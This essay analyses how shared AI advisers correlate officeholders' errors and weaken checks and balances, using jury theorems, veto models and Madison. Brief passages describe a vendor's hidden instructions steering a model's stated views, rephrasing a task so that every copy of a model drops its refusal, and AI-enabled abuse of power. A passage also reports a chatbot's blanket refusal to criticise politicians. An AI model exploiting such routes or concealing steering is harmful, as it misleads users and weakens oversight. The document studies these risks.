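In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how likely a majority vote is to be right. A group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Condorcet's theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Competence: every member has the same chance of being right, and it is above one half.
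- Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on whether any other member is.

If both hold, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. (The group needs an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With nine such judges, the majority is right in 90.1%.

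By this reasoning a large electorate would almost never choose wrongly, which is hard to believe. The weak assumption is that voters err independently. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their errors will still coincide if the same things mislead them. The encyclopedia's examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot or noisy room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced the independence assumption with a more realistic one, under which large groups still do better than small ones, as Condorcet concluded, but remain fallible.

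### What correlated judges are worth

A standard formula from statistics converts a group of judges who tend to make the same errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. The formula comes from averaging estimates. If n judges estimate a quantity independently, the variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r, which has the same effect as having fewer judges.

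Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 independent ones. Recruiting more hardly helps, since at that correlation all 435 members of the House are worth just under two. At the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between leading AI models, three models are worth 1.4. (The formula is exact for averaged estimates but only a rough guide to votes.)

Human experts' errors are correlated too. Vermeule points out that consulting twelve doctors won't help much if their training gave them all the same mistaken belief. He cites a review of laboratory experiments in which three to six opinions were enough to get most of the available gain in accuracy.

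In 1992 Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes and showed that a majority can still be right more often than its individual members, as long as the correlation is low enough. In one of Ladha's examples, which Vermeule retells, three experts are each right 80% of the time, and adding two people who are right only 30% of the time can make the group infallible.

Ten cases are enough to show how this could happen. Suppose that all three experts are right in seven of them, and only one expert is right in each of the other three, a different one each time. Each expert is then right in eight cases, but the majority is right in only seven, so the group does worse than any of its members. If two poor guessers join the group, and they are right in exactly the three cases where most of the experts fail, three of the five votes are correct in all ten cases.

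Real committees won't be this lucky, but the example explains a common defence of letting judges review agencies' decisions, which is that an outsider can protect against experts' tunnel vision. A judge who knows less about pesticides than the agency is still useful if the judge makes different mistakes. If the judge's clerk asks the same AI system that the agency used, the judge will probably know more about pesticides but may be a worse check on the agency.

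### A jury that sees the same evidence

Each of Ladha's voters has some independent access to the truth, so a large enough group can still approach certainty if the correlation is not too high. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) describe a jury that cannot approach certainty, however large it is.

In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. The jurors interpret the same evidence independently. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair can mislead the twelfth juror as easily as the first. Suppose an outsider knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit. The outsider should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, those ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

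If every piece of evidence is equally easy to interpret, and guilty and innocent defendants are equally likely to leave misleading evidence, the jury's accuracy is:

chance of a correct verdict = q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − m)

Evidence is misleading if even a perfect reader would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Here q is the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and m is the chance that a majority of jurors read it as a perfect reader would. Jurors can also get the right answer by accident if they misread misleading evidence.

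Suppose the evidence, read correctly, points to the right verdict 85% of the time (q), and each juror has a 70% chance of reading it correctly. One juror alone reaches the right verdict 64% of the time, three jurors 69.9% and nine jurors 78.1%. Adding jurors pushes the chance that a majority reads the evidence correctly (m) towards 1, which brings the jury's accuracy closer to 85% but cannot raise it above that.

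Unanimity also proves less when jurors share the same evidence. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and a court should convict only if it is more than 95% sure. Four independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time can meet that standard, because if all four vote guilty, the probability of guilt is 96.7%. If the jurors share evidence that is misleading 15% of the time, even a unanimous vote by ten million of them can't raise the probability above 85%.

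When both chambers and the president support a law, citizens take their agreement as evidence that the law is sound. Vermeule notes that when branches with different or opposing biases agree on a policy, the public has more reason to think it is correct. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all checked the policy with the same AI system.

Officeholders usually have evidence besides an AI system's answer. Legislators hold hearings and hear from constituents, and agencies collect public comments. Courts tend to have less, because American judges reviewing a regulation normally consider only the record the agency compiled. The agency and the court therefore shared their evidence long before AI, and the court contributed a separate reading of it. If a judge's clerk asks the agency's AI system what the record shows, the court and the agency also rely on the same reading.

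### From majorities to vetoes

Juries and panels of judges can decide by majority, but under the separation of powers a single veto is often enough to stop a measure, so different errors get through.

Suppose three bodies must all approve a measure, and each correctly judges whether it is good or bad 70% of the time, independently of the others. The 70% figure is invented, since nobody has measured how often a branch of government is right. A bad measure passes only if all three are wrong, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. A good one passes only if all three are right, which happens 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time.

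Now suppose all three follow one AI adviser that is right 85% of the time. They pass 15% of bad measures, more than five times the earlier 2.7%, and 85% of good ones. If they follow the adviser on half of all measures and judge independently on the rest, they pass 8.85% of bad ones.

| How the three bodies decide | Bad measures that pass | Good measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All must agree, independent judgments | 2.7% | 34.3% |
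| All must agree, adviser followed on half of measures | 8.85% | 59.65% |
| All must agree, adviser always followed | 15% | 85% |
| Majority rule, independent judgments | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Majority rule, adviser always followed | 15% | 85% |

The figures for bodies that follow the adviser on half of measures assume that they all follow it on the same half. If each body instead has an independent 50% chance of following it on any given measure, only 4.4% of bad measures pass, because at least one body still judges for itself on seven measures out of eight. The share of bad measures that pass therefore depends on how often officeholders rely on AI for the same measures, as well as on how much they rely on it overall.

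Under majority rule, the shared adviser is better on both counts. When each body has a veto, the shared adviser lets through more bad measures but also many more good ones, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. If good and bad proposals are equally common, three independent bodies that must all agree reach the right result 65.8% of the time, compared with 70% for one body deciding alone. Requiring all three to agree makes sense only if passing a bad law does more harm than blocking a good one, as Hamilton believed it does.

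In this example, the shared adviser passes an extra 50.7% of good measures and an extra 12.3% of bad ones compared with independent vetoes. If good and bad proposals are equally common, independent vetoes are better only when passing a bad measure does more than about 4.1 times as much harm as blocking a good one (50.7 ÷ 12.3). If bad proposals outnumber good ones by three to one, the figure falls to 1.4.

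The example also makes the independent bodies look better than they would be in practice, because officeholders share many mistaken beliefs even without AI. Suppose that on 30% of measures all three follow the same conventional wisdom, which is right 70% of the time, and that they judge the rest independently. They would then pass 10.9% of bad measures and 45% of good ones. Switching to the AI adviser would let through about four more of every hundred bad measures and 40 more of every hundred good ones. Passing a bad law would have to be almost ten times as harmful as losing a good one to justify rejecting the adviser.

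An adviser with 97.3% accuracy would strengthen the case further. It would let through no more bad measures than three perfectly independent vetoes and would pass nearly three times as many good ones.

### Two chambers that want the same thing

Long before AI, people argued about redundant reviewers when they debated second legislative chambers. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that if two chambers represented the same people, the second was useless at best. James Wilson, who took part in Pennsylvania's debate over adding a second chamber, disagreed. Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?* sums up his argument as "two heads are better than one". Two chambers can put together more information than one, even if they answer to the same voters.

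*An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (Rogers 2001) presents a formal model of two chambers that have identical preferences but are uncertain about the facts. The two can still pass objectively better laws than a single chamber would if they are "acoustically separated". Testa's *Bicameralism* explains that each chamber assesses the facts independently, and they exchange what they have learned when they reconcile their versions of a bill. Law & Liberty compares this to a company that gives the same problem to two teams, expecting them to start with different ideas.

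A shared adviser can remove the separation Rogers describes. Aides in two chambers may never speak to each other and still begin with the same list of options because they asked the same chatbot. If the chambers have the same preferences and rely entirely on the same information, Bentham's objection is correct and the second chamber adds nothing.

Some defences of two chambers don't depend on information. Testa credits Levmore (1992) and the political scientist William Riker with an argument about stability. In a single chamber, majority voting can cycle, with one majority preferring A to B, another preferring B to C, and a third preferring C to A. Dividing the members into two chambers that must both agree can break the cycle.

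Przeworski credits Levmore with the related point that two chambers work like a supermajority rule, because a motion that would pass by a simple majority in one chamber may fail when two must approve it. Both effects remain when the chambers share an adviser, unless the adviser changes which policies members prefer. But making bills harder to pass is a poor substitute for a second chamber that can tell good bills from bad ones.

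A second chamber can also learn from the first one's vote. In another model that Testa describes, senators can't be sure of a bill's quality, so they approve House bills only if a large enough majority of the House supported them. A lopsided vote suggests that many members separately judged the bill to be good. If those members all got their opinion from one AI system, the Senate may learn little more from a vote of 400 to 35 than that system's answer.

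All of this assumes that a second chamber does its own checking, and many lack the capacity to. Brown and Garlick (2023) compared American state legislatures and found that where they have less capacity to work on policy, the two chambers divide up the agenda and largely endorse each other's bills, while better-equipped second chambers approve fewer of the first chamber's bills. Without a shared AI adviser, a legislature as thinly staffed as South Dakota's may get no second opinion. An AI system used by both chambers could still find problems that the first chamber never asked it about.

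### Officeholders who hold back their doubts

The veto calculation assumes that each body votes for what it believes. In a 1998 paper on juries, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed why people might not do this when a decision must be unanimous.

Suppose the president privately thinks a bill is bad. The president's veto matters only if both chambers have passed the bill, and if they voted honestly, both thought it was good. If all three are equally reliable, the chambers' two favourable opinions outweigh the president's doubt, and there is a 70% chance that the bill is good. The president should therefore sign it. But each chamber can reason in the same way and start passing bills that it doubts, which makes its approval less informative.

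If good and bad bills are equally common, and blocking a good one is as harmful as passing a bad one, these incentives balance when each body approves about 31% of the bills it thinks are bad. In that case, 14.1% of bad bills and 50.1% of good ones pass. The independent bodies are now hardly better than the AI adviser at stopping bad bills, and much worse at passing good ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that making the group larger doesn't solve the problem. As a jury grows, its chance of a mistake falls towards zero under other voting rules, but not under unanimity.

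This strengthens the case for a shared adviser only where the case was already good. If officeholders think a bad law does more than 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one, the president in the example should veto the bill, so everyone can vote honestly. Independent vetoes become better than the adviser only when that ratio reaches 4.1, and officeholders would then have no reason to hide their doubts.

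The bodies that must approve a bill might still fail to read it. *Too Many Steps of Review?*, an essay in Law & Liberty, describes university paperwork that went to several offices for approval and came back with glaring errors because everyone assumed that someone else would read it carefully. The essay argues that the same thing can happen between branches of government, and that several reviewers can then do worse than one.

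Suppose a careful reading finds a certain flaw 70% of the time. One office that reads every bill carefully will catch the flaw in 70% of the bills that contain it. If three offices each independently read only one bill in five carefully, together they will catch it in 36%. A shared AI adviser could raise or lower that rate. It can read every bill for every office without a lapse in attention, but it also gives each office another reason to assume that the checking has already happened.

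Expecting a review can also make people more careful. Vermeule calls this a sentinel effect, and some studies suggest it is the main benefit of compulsory second opinions in medicine. An agency that expects a sceptical judge will probably check its reasoning more thoroughly. But if it can test its draft on the AI system the judge uses, it has less reason to look for flaws that the system misses.

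### Reviewing what someone else has decided

Branches often act in sequence, so the Senate knows how the House voted and a court knows what the agency decided. Vermeule sees a benefit and a danger in this, since a later reviewer can learn from the earlier one or simply copy it.

Officeholders can be rational to copy earlier decisions. If the House and the Senate have each approved a bill on their own judgment, a president who is no more reliable than they are should trust their combined view over a private doubt. But if the president always does this, the three vetoes catch no more errors than two would, and 9% of bad measures pass. Economists call this an information cascade. Each later reviewer ignores their own information because earlier decisions seem to outweigh it, so a long series of approvals can depend on the first one or two.

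When all officeholders trust the same AI adviser, a cascade can start with the first one. Suppose good and bad measures are equally common, the adviser is right 85% of the time, and each officeholder's independent judgment is right 70% of the time. If the adviser approves a measure that the House thinks is bad, there is a 71% chance that the adviser is right, so the House should follow it. The same reasoning applies to the Senate and the president. But if all three privately thought the measure was bad and compared notes, they should conclude that there is a 69% chance that the adviser is wrong, and so should not defer to it.

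The loss adds up. Out of every 1,000 bad measures, the adviser approves 150. Left to themselves, at least one of the three bodies would have rejected about 146 of those. (This assumes that their errors have nothing to do with the adviser's. If the same cases are hard for everyone, they would have caught fewer.)

A second reviewer can avoid copying the first opinion by not seeing it. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, has a related unwritten rule. One deputy drafts an opinion, and a second deputy who had no part in it reviews the draft. The second deputy sees the first one's reasoning but has no loyalty to it. If both deputies use the same AI system, the second may still reason the same way. Vermeule makes a similar point about professional training, which can give two experts the same blind spot even if neither knows what the other thinks.

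Asking the AI system again doesn't help much. People who estimate a quantity twice, with a delay in between, and average the results are usually more accurate than people who estimate it once. Averaging repeated answers from one AI system can similarly reduce the random variation that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found in legal answers. But any consistent bias will remain however many times an officeholder asks.

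Later reviewers add most when they have information that earlier ones lacked. Courts are well placed to get such information because, as Law & Liberty notes, they usually review a law after it has taken effect, in cases brought by people it has harmed, who know a good deal about its effects. A farmer who can show that a pesticide law ruined a crop gives the judge a fact that neither Congress nor its AI adviser had when the law passed. The judge's clerk may ask the same AI system about the case, but it will have different evidence to work with.

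### Errors that no body sees

An adviser that is right 97.3% of the time lets through as many bad measures on average as three independent vetoes, but its errors are likely to cluster. Suppose 100 bills over several years contain the same flaw, such as a legal term that doesn't mean what it appears to. Independent bodies would pass about three of them. A shared adviser will stop all 100 if it interprets the term correctly, but may approve all 100 if it doesn't. A government can recover more easily from three bad laws than from 100, even if the average number passed is the same.

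Errors are also harder to spot when the bodies share an adviser. Under majority rule, three independent bodies are wrong more often than the adviser, in 21.6% of cases against 15%. But one body disagrees with seven out of eight of those wrong decisions, which gives journalists, litigants or a later legislature a reason to look again. When all three follow the adviser, they agree whether it is right or wrong, so an outsider can't use disagreement to tell which decisions deserve a second look.

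How much harm a shared error does depends on the stakes. Vermeule argues that when the right answer is only slightly better than the wrong one, it does little harm if everyone makes the same mistake. Most bills that adjust a filing deadline or rename a post office fit this description, and for them a shared adviser that is usually right seems better than three hurried offices that aren't. Congress can also fix a bad deadline the following year, but it can't undo a war. One common argument for requiring its approval before a war is that this forces the country to stop and think again. If the members of Congress and the president's advisers have all asked the same AI system whether the enemy will back down, the vote will still cause a delay but may not provide a second opinion.

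## Does ambition still counteract ambition when officeholders delegate judgment to AI?

Congress can give a second opinion on a war only if the president has to ask for one. Presidents have sometimes used force without asking, and if Congress never objects, it will gradually lose the power to decide. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison tried to explain why officeholders would object.

### Madison's argument

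Madison starts by admitting that assigning powers to each department in a written constitution isn't enough. He thinks such "exterior provisions" have proved inadequate, so the departments have to keep each other in their places.

Madison argues that each department needs a will of its own. Ideally, the people would choose the members of all three departments through channels "having no communication whatever with one another". He relaxes this rule for judges because they need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

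Officeholders also need "constitutional means" to resist the other departments, such as the president's veto, and "personal motives" to use them. Madison wants to supply the motives by tying officeholders' own interests to the powers of their offices, so that a senator who enjoys being important has a reason to defend the Senate's powers. Rival interests then make up for a lack of public spirit, which he calls "the defect of better motives".

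Finally, the defences should match the danger. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest department, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers elected in different ways. The president was weaker and needed a veto, but Madison doubted that even an absolute veto would be enough. A president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He hoped the weaker chamber would sometimes side with the president.

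An AI system that works as its developers intend has no ambition to win new powers for the branch that uses it, or to defend the powers that branch already has. Madison feared ambition in a branch seeking more power, but he also relied on it to make the other branches resist. Suppose an ambitious president uses AI to look for new powers, and senators let AI decide which of the president's claims to contest. The president still wants to win, but the Senate's side has someone with that motive only if the senators take an interest in what they have delegated.

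### Noticing an encroachment

For an office to resist an encroachment by another branch, someone has to notice it, care about it, build a case against it and act. All four steps are necessary, so an office that cares about only one encroachment in ten will resist at most one in ten, however good it is at the other three.

Encroachments by one branch on another are easy to miss. A thousand-page spending bill might contain a clause that lets the president move money between programmes without asking Congress. An overworked aide may never reach that page, but an AI system can read the whole bill, so AI advice could help Congress notice encroachments even if the president uses the same system.

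But what the aide learns will depend on the question. The chatbots that Carvão and colleagues tested mentioned the lesser provisions of an export rule only when given a detailed checklist. An aide who asks for a summary of the spending bill may likewise learn about the money for roads but not the clause. If aides in both chambers ask the same system for the same summary, both chambers may miss it.

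Lawyers can also disagree about whether an action is an encroachment. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can keep American forces in "hostilities" without Congress's approval. In 2011, senior lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel and the Defense Department objected on legal grounds to continuing the military intervention in Libya. Lawyers in the White House and the State Department defended it, and President Obama sided with them.

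These lawyers all worked for the executive, but in different offices, and the president at least heard that the law might be against him. If every office had asked the same AI system a neutral question, all four might have given him the same answer.

### Caring about it

*Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a review of a book about Congress's powers, argues that it matters a great deal whether officials are motivated by law, party ambition, loyalty to their institution or a wish to protect their jurisdiction. It is hard to see how anyone could begin a theory of the institutions these officials run without some account of their motives.

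Madison's account of those motives has many critics. In 2005 the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that officials have many interests, few of which depend on making their institution bigger or richer. A representative may want to be re-elected, get a river in her district cleaned up and join the next cabinet. She might achieve all three by deferring to the president.

In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), Levinson argues that constitutional rules can succeed only if officials, popular majorities and interest groups are committed to upholding them. He also criticizes Madison for never explaining why the branches would compete instead of colluding. Eric Posner and Vermeule go further, arguing that the separation of powers has "collapsed" because Madison was wrong to expect ambitious officials to support the institutions they occupy. Officials are often loyal to their party instead of their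 branch.

If these critics are right, shared AI advice can do less damage to the rivalry between the branches than Madison's theory suggests, because members of Congress were already not defending Congress before they had chatbots.

But some officials do defend their institutions. In 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy, James Comey, resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme they believed was unlawful, although both were the president's own political appointees. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration claimed broad powers for the presidency, even though a Republican Congress would probably have granted many of them by statute. In 1946 Congress passed the Legislative Reorganization Act, which strengthened its supervision of the executive and cut the number of House committees from 48 to 19.

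The example from Congress is eighty years old, which suggests that institutional loyalty is weaker there than in the executive and the courts. Advice from the same AI systems could therefore do more damage among government lawyers and judges' clerks than among legislative aides, even though the aides use AI more than judges do.

That loyalty comes partly from who takes the job and partly from working there. A new lawyer at the Justice Department learns from older colleagues which requests from the White House the department has traditionally refused. She also has to face those colleagues if she gives in to such a request, and I suspect this matters more than the information, which a chatbot could give her if she thought to ask. If AI takes over the drafting that junior lawyers used to do with senior ones, the junior lawyers may know the department's traditions but feel little attachment to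 them.

Shared advice could also weaken resistance without making anyone care less. Suppose the president claims the right to redirect money that Congress controls, and both sides ask the same AI system how to settle the dispute. If it recommends meeting halfway and they agree, Congress keeps control of half the money. If the president makes the same claim on the remainder every year, Congress will control only a sixteenth of the original sum after four such settlements. Each compromise looks fair by itself but rewards the side that made the claim. A human mediator could make the same mistake, but the two sides would normally know they shared a mediator, whereas they might not know they were consulting the same AI system.

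### Rival bodies and collusion

Economists have formalized the argument that rivalry protects the public. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, describe a constitution as an incomplete contract. It can assign decision-making power but can't specify every decision in advance, which leaves officials room to abuse their power. Elections are the main restraint, but they aren't sufficient. Dividing power between two bodies helps if their interests conflict and policy requires both to agree.

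A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a government can raise up to £100 million a year, and public services cost £60 million. A single ruler can steal the whole £100 million and lose the next election, or steal a smaller amount every year and stay in office. If the ruler values next year's money at 80% of this year's, and so on, stealing an amount r every year is worth five times r:

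r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = r ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5r

£20 million a year is worth the same to the ruler as £100 million at once. If voters tolerate only less than £20 million a year, the ruler does better by taking everything and leaving. Elections can therefore reduce theft to £20 million a year, but no lower.

Now suppose a legislature decides how much money to raise and an executive spends it. The legislature has no access to the money, and voters will vote its members out if they raise more than £75 million. The most the executive can steal at once is now £75 million, which is worth £15 million a year. That leaves £60 million for services, and dividing the power has reduced the theft by a quarter.

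Collusion undoes this by turning the two bodies into, in effect, a single ruler. Suppose being in office is worth £4 million a year to the legislature's members, or £20 million over time. If they raise the full £100 million, the executive can steal £25 million more than before. The members will lose the next election, which costs them the £16 million that their later years in office would have been worth. Any secret payment from the executive between £16 million and £25 million leaves both sides better off, while the public gets no services that year.

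In Persson, Roland and Tabellini's companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, voters gain by playing one body against the other, so the rules for appointing officials have to prevent collusion. But separation can backfire by creating a common pool problem. If each body can spend without the other's consent, both draw on the same funds, and neither has much reason to leave any unspent.

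In this model, a shared adviser wouldn't cause collusion by itself, because it doesn't pay bribes and it leaves the conflict of interest between the legislature and the executive unchanged. But it could produce much the same result by misleading the legislature about what things cost.

Suppose the legislature and the executive use the same AI system to estimate the cost of public services, and the estimate is £80 million. The calculation that led to a budget of £75 million now leads to a budget of £100 million, because at that cost the public has to tolerate £20 million of theft. While running the services, the executive discovers that they cost only £60 million. It provides them in full and keeps the other £40 million. Nobody has taken a bribe, and voters have received every service they expected. The legislature still wants to limit the theft, but it knows about only £20 million of it.

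According to Persson and colleagues, separating powers, with proper checks, also helps voters draw out information. In this example, a legislature with its own estimate could have exposed the £40 million, but one that asks the executive's AI system for a second estimate will probably get £80 million again.

### Building the case

Sharing an AI model does much less harm once officeholders have decided to resist, because each branch can use the same model to produce arguments for its own side. Coan and Surden found that models reverse their answers when given standard counterarguments. This is a problem for a judge who wants a neutral opinion, but it means an advocate can get arguments for either side.

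The House sued the Obama administration for spending money that Congress had not appropriated, and in 2016 a federal court agreed that the spending was unconstitutional. If the case arose today, lawyers for the House and the administration could each ask Claude for their side's best argument about whether Congress had approved the money, and both would get useful material.

AI may help the weaker side more. A congressional committee has far fewer lawyers than the executive, and AI could narrow that gap. People told the Washington Post that the House was adopting AI to keep pace with the executive, a motive quite close to what Madison meant by ambition. If the Transportation Department can get a regulation ready for review in 30 days, a committee that needs six months to understand it can't do much to check the department.

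But the comparison with lawyers works well only once someone in the House has decided to contest an order and asks the model to argue the House's side. An aide who only wants to know what an order does gets the same default answer as everyone else, and so may not notice that the House has a case.

The product's settings can also make it harder for one branch to check another. Copilot declines requests from House staff to criticise a party, politician or political group, according to the Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. This restriction applies equally to both parties, but it may put Congress at a disadvantage against the president. A committee that accuses the president of exceeding his powers has to criticise him, whereas his staff can defend the policy without criticising anyone. The restriction may be only a nuisance in practice, because an aide can ask whether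 an order complies with a statute, or switch to another chatbot.

Coan and Surden's cases weren't disputes between branches, so they don't show whether models argue equally well for each branch. Researchers could test this directly using past disputes, such as the ones over Libya and the House's lawsuit, with the names and parties removed. They would give a model the same facts three times, asking it to act once as a lawyer for Congress, once as a lawyer for the president and once as an aide writing a summary. Experienced lawyers would grade the two lawyers' arguments without knowing which model wrote them.

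The summaries might be more revealing than the arguments, because they would show whether the model points out a threat to Congress's powers without being asked. The researchers would also need some invented disputes, since a model's output on a famous case may reflect who actually won.

### Acting, and the staff who can refuse

Officeholders resist by vetoing a bill, withholding money, issuing a subpoena or striking down a law. They can also resist by declining to act. Sunstein points out that Congress might authorise a department to regulate part of the economy, and the department might answer "not now" or even "not ever". Someone has to make each of these decisions, and that person may have different habits and incentives from the people who passed the law.

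*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argue that human staff are a check on power. A leader who wants to abuse an office usually needs other people to draft the orders, move the money and carry out the plan. Any of them can refuse or tell a journalist. If AI systems do this work instead, the leader needs fewer people to cooperate, and fewer people know about the plan.

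Suppose an unlawful plan needs 20 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that at least one refuses or leaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance falls to 14%. The real difference could be smaller, because leaders choose people they trust, and one refusal may not stop a plan if someone else will take over.

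Staff in one branch also help the other branches notice encroachments. ProPublica's report on the Transportation Department's plans to use Gemini relied partly on interviews with the department's staff. If a department needed hardly any staff to write its regulations, Congress might hear about such plans much later, even if nobody in Congress used AI.

Staff are an imperfect check. An official who refuses an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one, and officials may quietly delay a policy that a newly elected president promised voters. Leaks can expose abuses, but they can also expose intelligence sources or wreck a negotiation.

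AI systems can refuse too, because developers train them to decline some requests. But 20 copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way, whereas 20 employees each decide separately whether to take part. If the model recognises the plan as an abuse, its copies' refusals could stop the plan more reliably than staff would. But if someone finds wording for the task that one copy accepts, the others will probably accept it as well.

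Much depends on whether officials use AI for advice and drafting or delegate the work entirely. A department that drafts its orders with Gemini still has people who can object to the orders if they read them. An official who signs a hundred AI-written documents a day can still refuse to sign one, but may not know that any of them is objectionable.

Delegating to AI could leave better evidence than delegating to human staff, because an AI system can keep a complete record of its instructions, while people forget or lie. The record helps other branches only if they can obtain it. AlgorithmWatch couldn't get the German digital minister's prompts even with a freedom of information request.

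## Do AI developers set the agenda for every branch?

When officials use AI to draft documents, the companies that develop the AI may influence a decision before any official reads the draft. Political scientists have long studied the similar power of whoever writes a proposal that others must accept or reject.

### The power to propose

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the standard model in 1978. Officials such as a school board want to spend as much as possible, but voters have to approve the budget. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a fixed fallback. Voters will accept any budget closer to the one they want than the fallback is, so the officials can get anything up to this limit:

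limit = 2 × budget that voters want − fallback

The board can get more money when the fallback is worse for voters. If voters want to spend £100 million and the fallback is £70 million, the board can get almost £130 million. If the fallback is only £40 million, it can get almost £160 million.

Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to veto players. The agenda setter proposes whichever option it likes best among those the others would accept.

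In the pesticide example, the current law is set at 5. Once the president, the Senate and the House share an AI system's belief about the harm, they want 6, 7 and 8 respectively. Anything between 5 and 7 can pass. If the president writes the bill, he or she will propose 6, and both chambers will accept it. If the House writes it, the House will propose just under 7, because the president prefers the current law to anything above 7 (2 × 6 − 5). As in the thermostat example, the outcomes differ only because the proposer does.

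Agenda power can also magnify a shared mistake. Suppose the AI system had rated the pesticide as even more dangerous, so that everyone wanted a law one point stricter, at 7, 8 and 9. The president's limit would rise to 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, and the House's bill would go from just under 7 to just under 9. A one-point shift in what everyone wants moves the law by two points, because the president wants a stricter law and is also less willing to keep the current one. If the president wrote the bill, it would move by only one point, from 6 to 7.

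Tsebelis argues that Congress is the agenda setter in a presidential system, because it settles the text of a bill and the president can only sign or veto it. Presidents keep asking for a line-item veto, which would let them strike out single items, and he takes this as a sign of how little they control legislation. In parliamentary systems the government usually sets the agenda.

An American agency can also move first by issuing a regulation. If Congress has already let an agency that answers to the president decide how tightly to restrict the pesticide, the agency can choose 6. The two chambers want a stricter rule, but the president will veto any bill that imposes one.

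Writing the first draft doesn't by itself make someone an agenda setter. Tsebelis reserves that term for whoever can alter the text at will and then present the others with a finished bill. President Clinton's administration drafted a detailed healthcare plan, but congressional committees then considered so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed.

### An adviser that makes no offer

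In veto player theory, an agenda setter makes proposals that others must accept or reject as they stand. An AI system isn't one, because nobody has to take or leave its draft. Rejecting a bill leaves the existing law in place, but an aide who rejects a chatbot's suggestion can ask for another one, edit it or write her own.

The AI system's influence comes from the options she doesn't think to ask for. Suppose a House aide asks how Congress could restrict the pesticide, and the system lists laws at 5.5, 6 and 6.5. The House could have got almost 7, so picking the strictest option on the list costs it nearly half a point. She will look further only if it seems worth the trouble:

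chance of a better option × how much better it is > cost of looking

If a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system's list omits an option half a point better than any it includes, looking further is worth 0.1 points to her. On a busy afternoon, that may not justify an hour with the committee's experts. A polished list that looks complete makes her think an omission is less likely, so it can influence her more than a sketchy list that leaves out the same option.

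The Senate could normally repair the omission, since it wants 7 and can amend the bill. Suppose each chamber has a 50% chance of overlooking the stricter option. Both will overlook it 25% of the time if they search separately, and 50% of the time if they work from the same list.

Defaults can have a similar effect. A drafting tool might, by default, end every bill with a clause letting the relevant agency fill in the details. Aides could delete the clause in seconds, but many would leave it in because it looks like standard wording. After a few hundred bills, Congress would have given the executive a good deal of power without any member having wanted to.

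Romer and Rosenthal's officials know what they want, so an outsider can predict which way they will push. An AI developer usually has no position on pesticides and may not know what its model leaves out. Bills about AI companies are an exception. OpenAI (2025) says in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models should criticise OpenAI when a user asks. That helps an aide who already wants to criticise the company, but it doesn't ensure that a model's list of ways to regulate AI includes the ones OpenAI would like least.

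### From the developer to the aide's screen

A developer's choices reach an aide through training guided by the model specification, then through the vendor's system prompt, and often through a filter that can block a question or an answer.

OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. Root rules come first, and nobody outside OpenAI can override them. System rules come second, and OpenAI can vary them between products or for younger users. Instructions from vendors (OpenAI calls them "developers") come third, and instructions from users come fourth. Guidelines come last, and a model can drop them if the context suggests it should. An officeholder using a vendor's product is a user, so their instructions rank below the vendor's and below OpenAI's root and system rules.

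OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the arrangement similarly: OpenAI sets boundaries, vendors direct their products within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the room that remains.

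An example in OpenAI's 2025 version shows how much latitude this gives a vendor. The vendor instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer is an unqualified no, with reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A company that sold legislators a research tool could do the same, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception.

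An aide who suspects this can't rely on asking the model. By default, it keeps the wording of the vendor's instructions private, and it may decline to confirm that confidential instructions exist. OpenAI doesn't want the model to mislead users by quietly following hidden instructions, except when the vendor has explicitly marked them as confidential.

OpenAI makes stronger promises about transparency for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It encourages, but doesn't require, vendors and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to keep the same promises. A member of the public with a personal account may therefore have a firmer assurance of transparency than a Senate aide using an account provided by the Senate.

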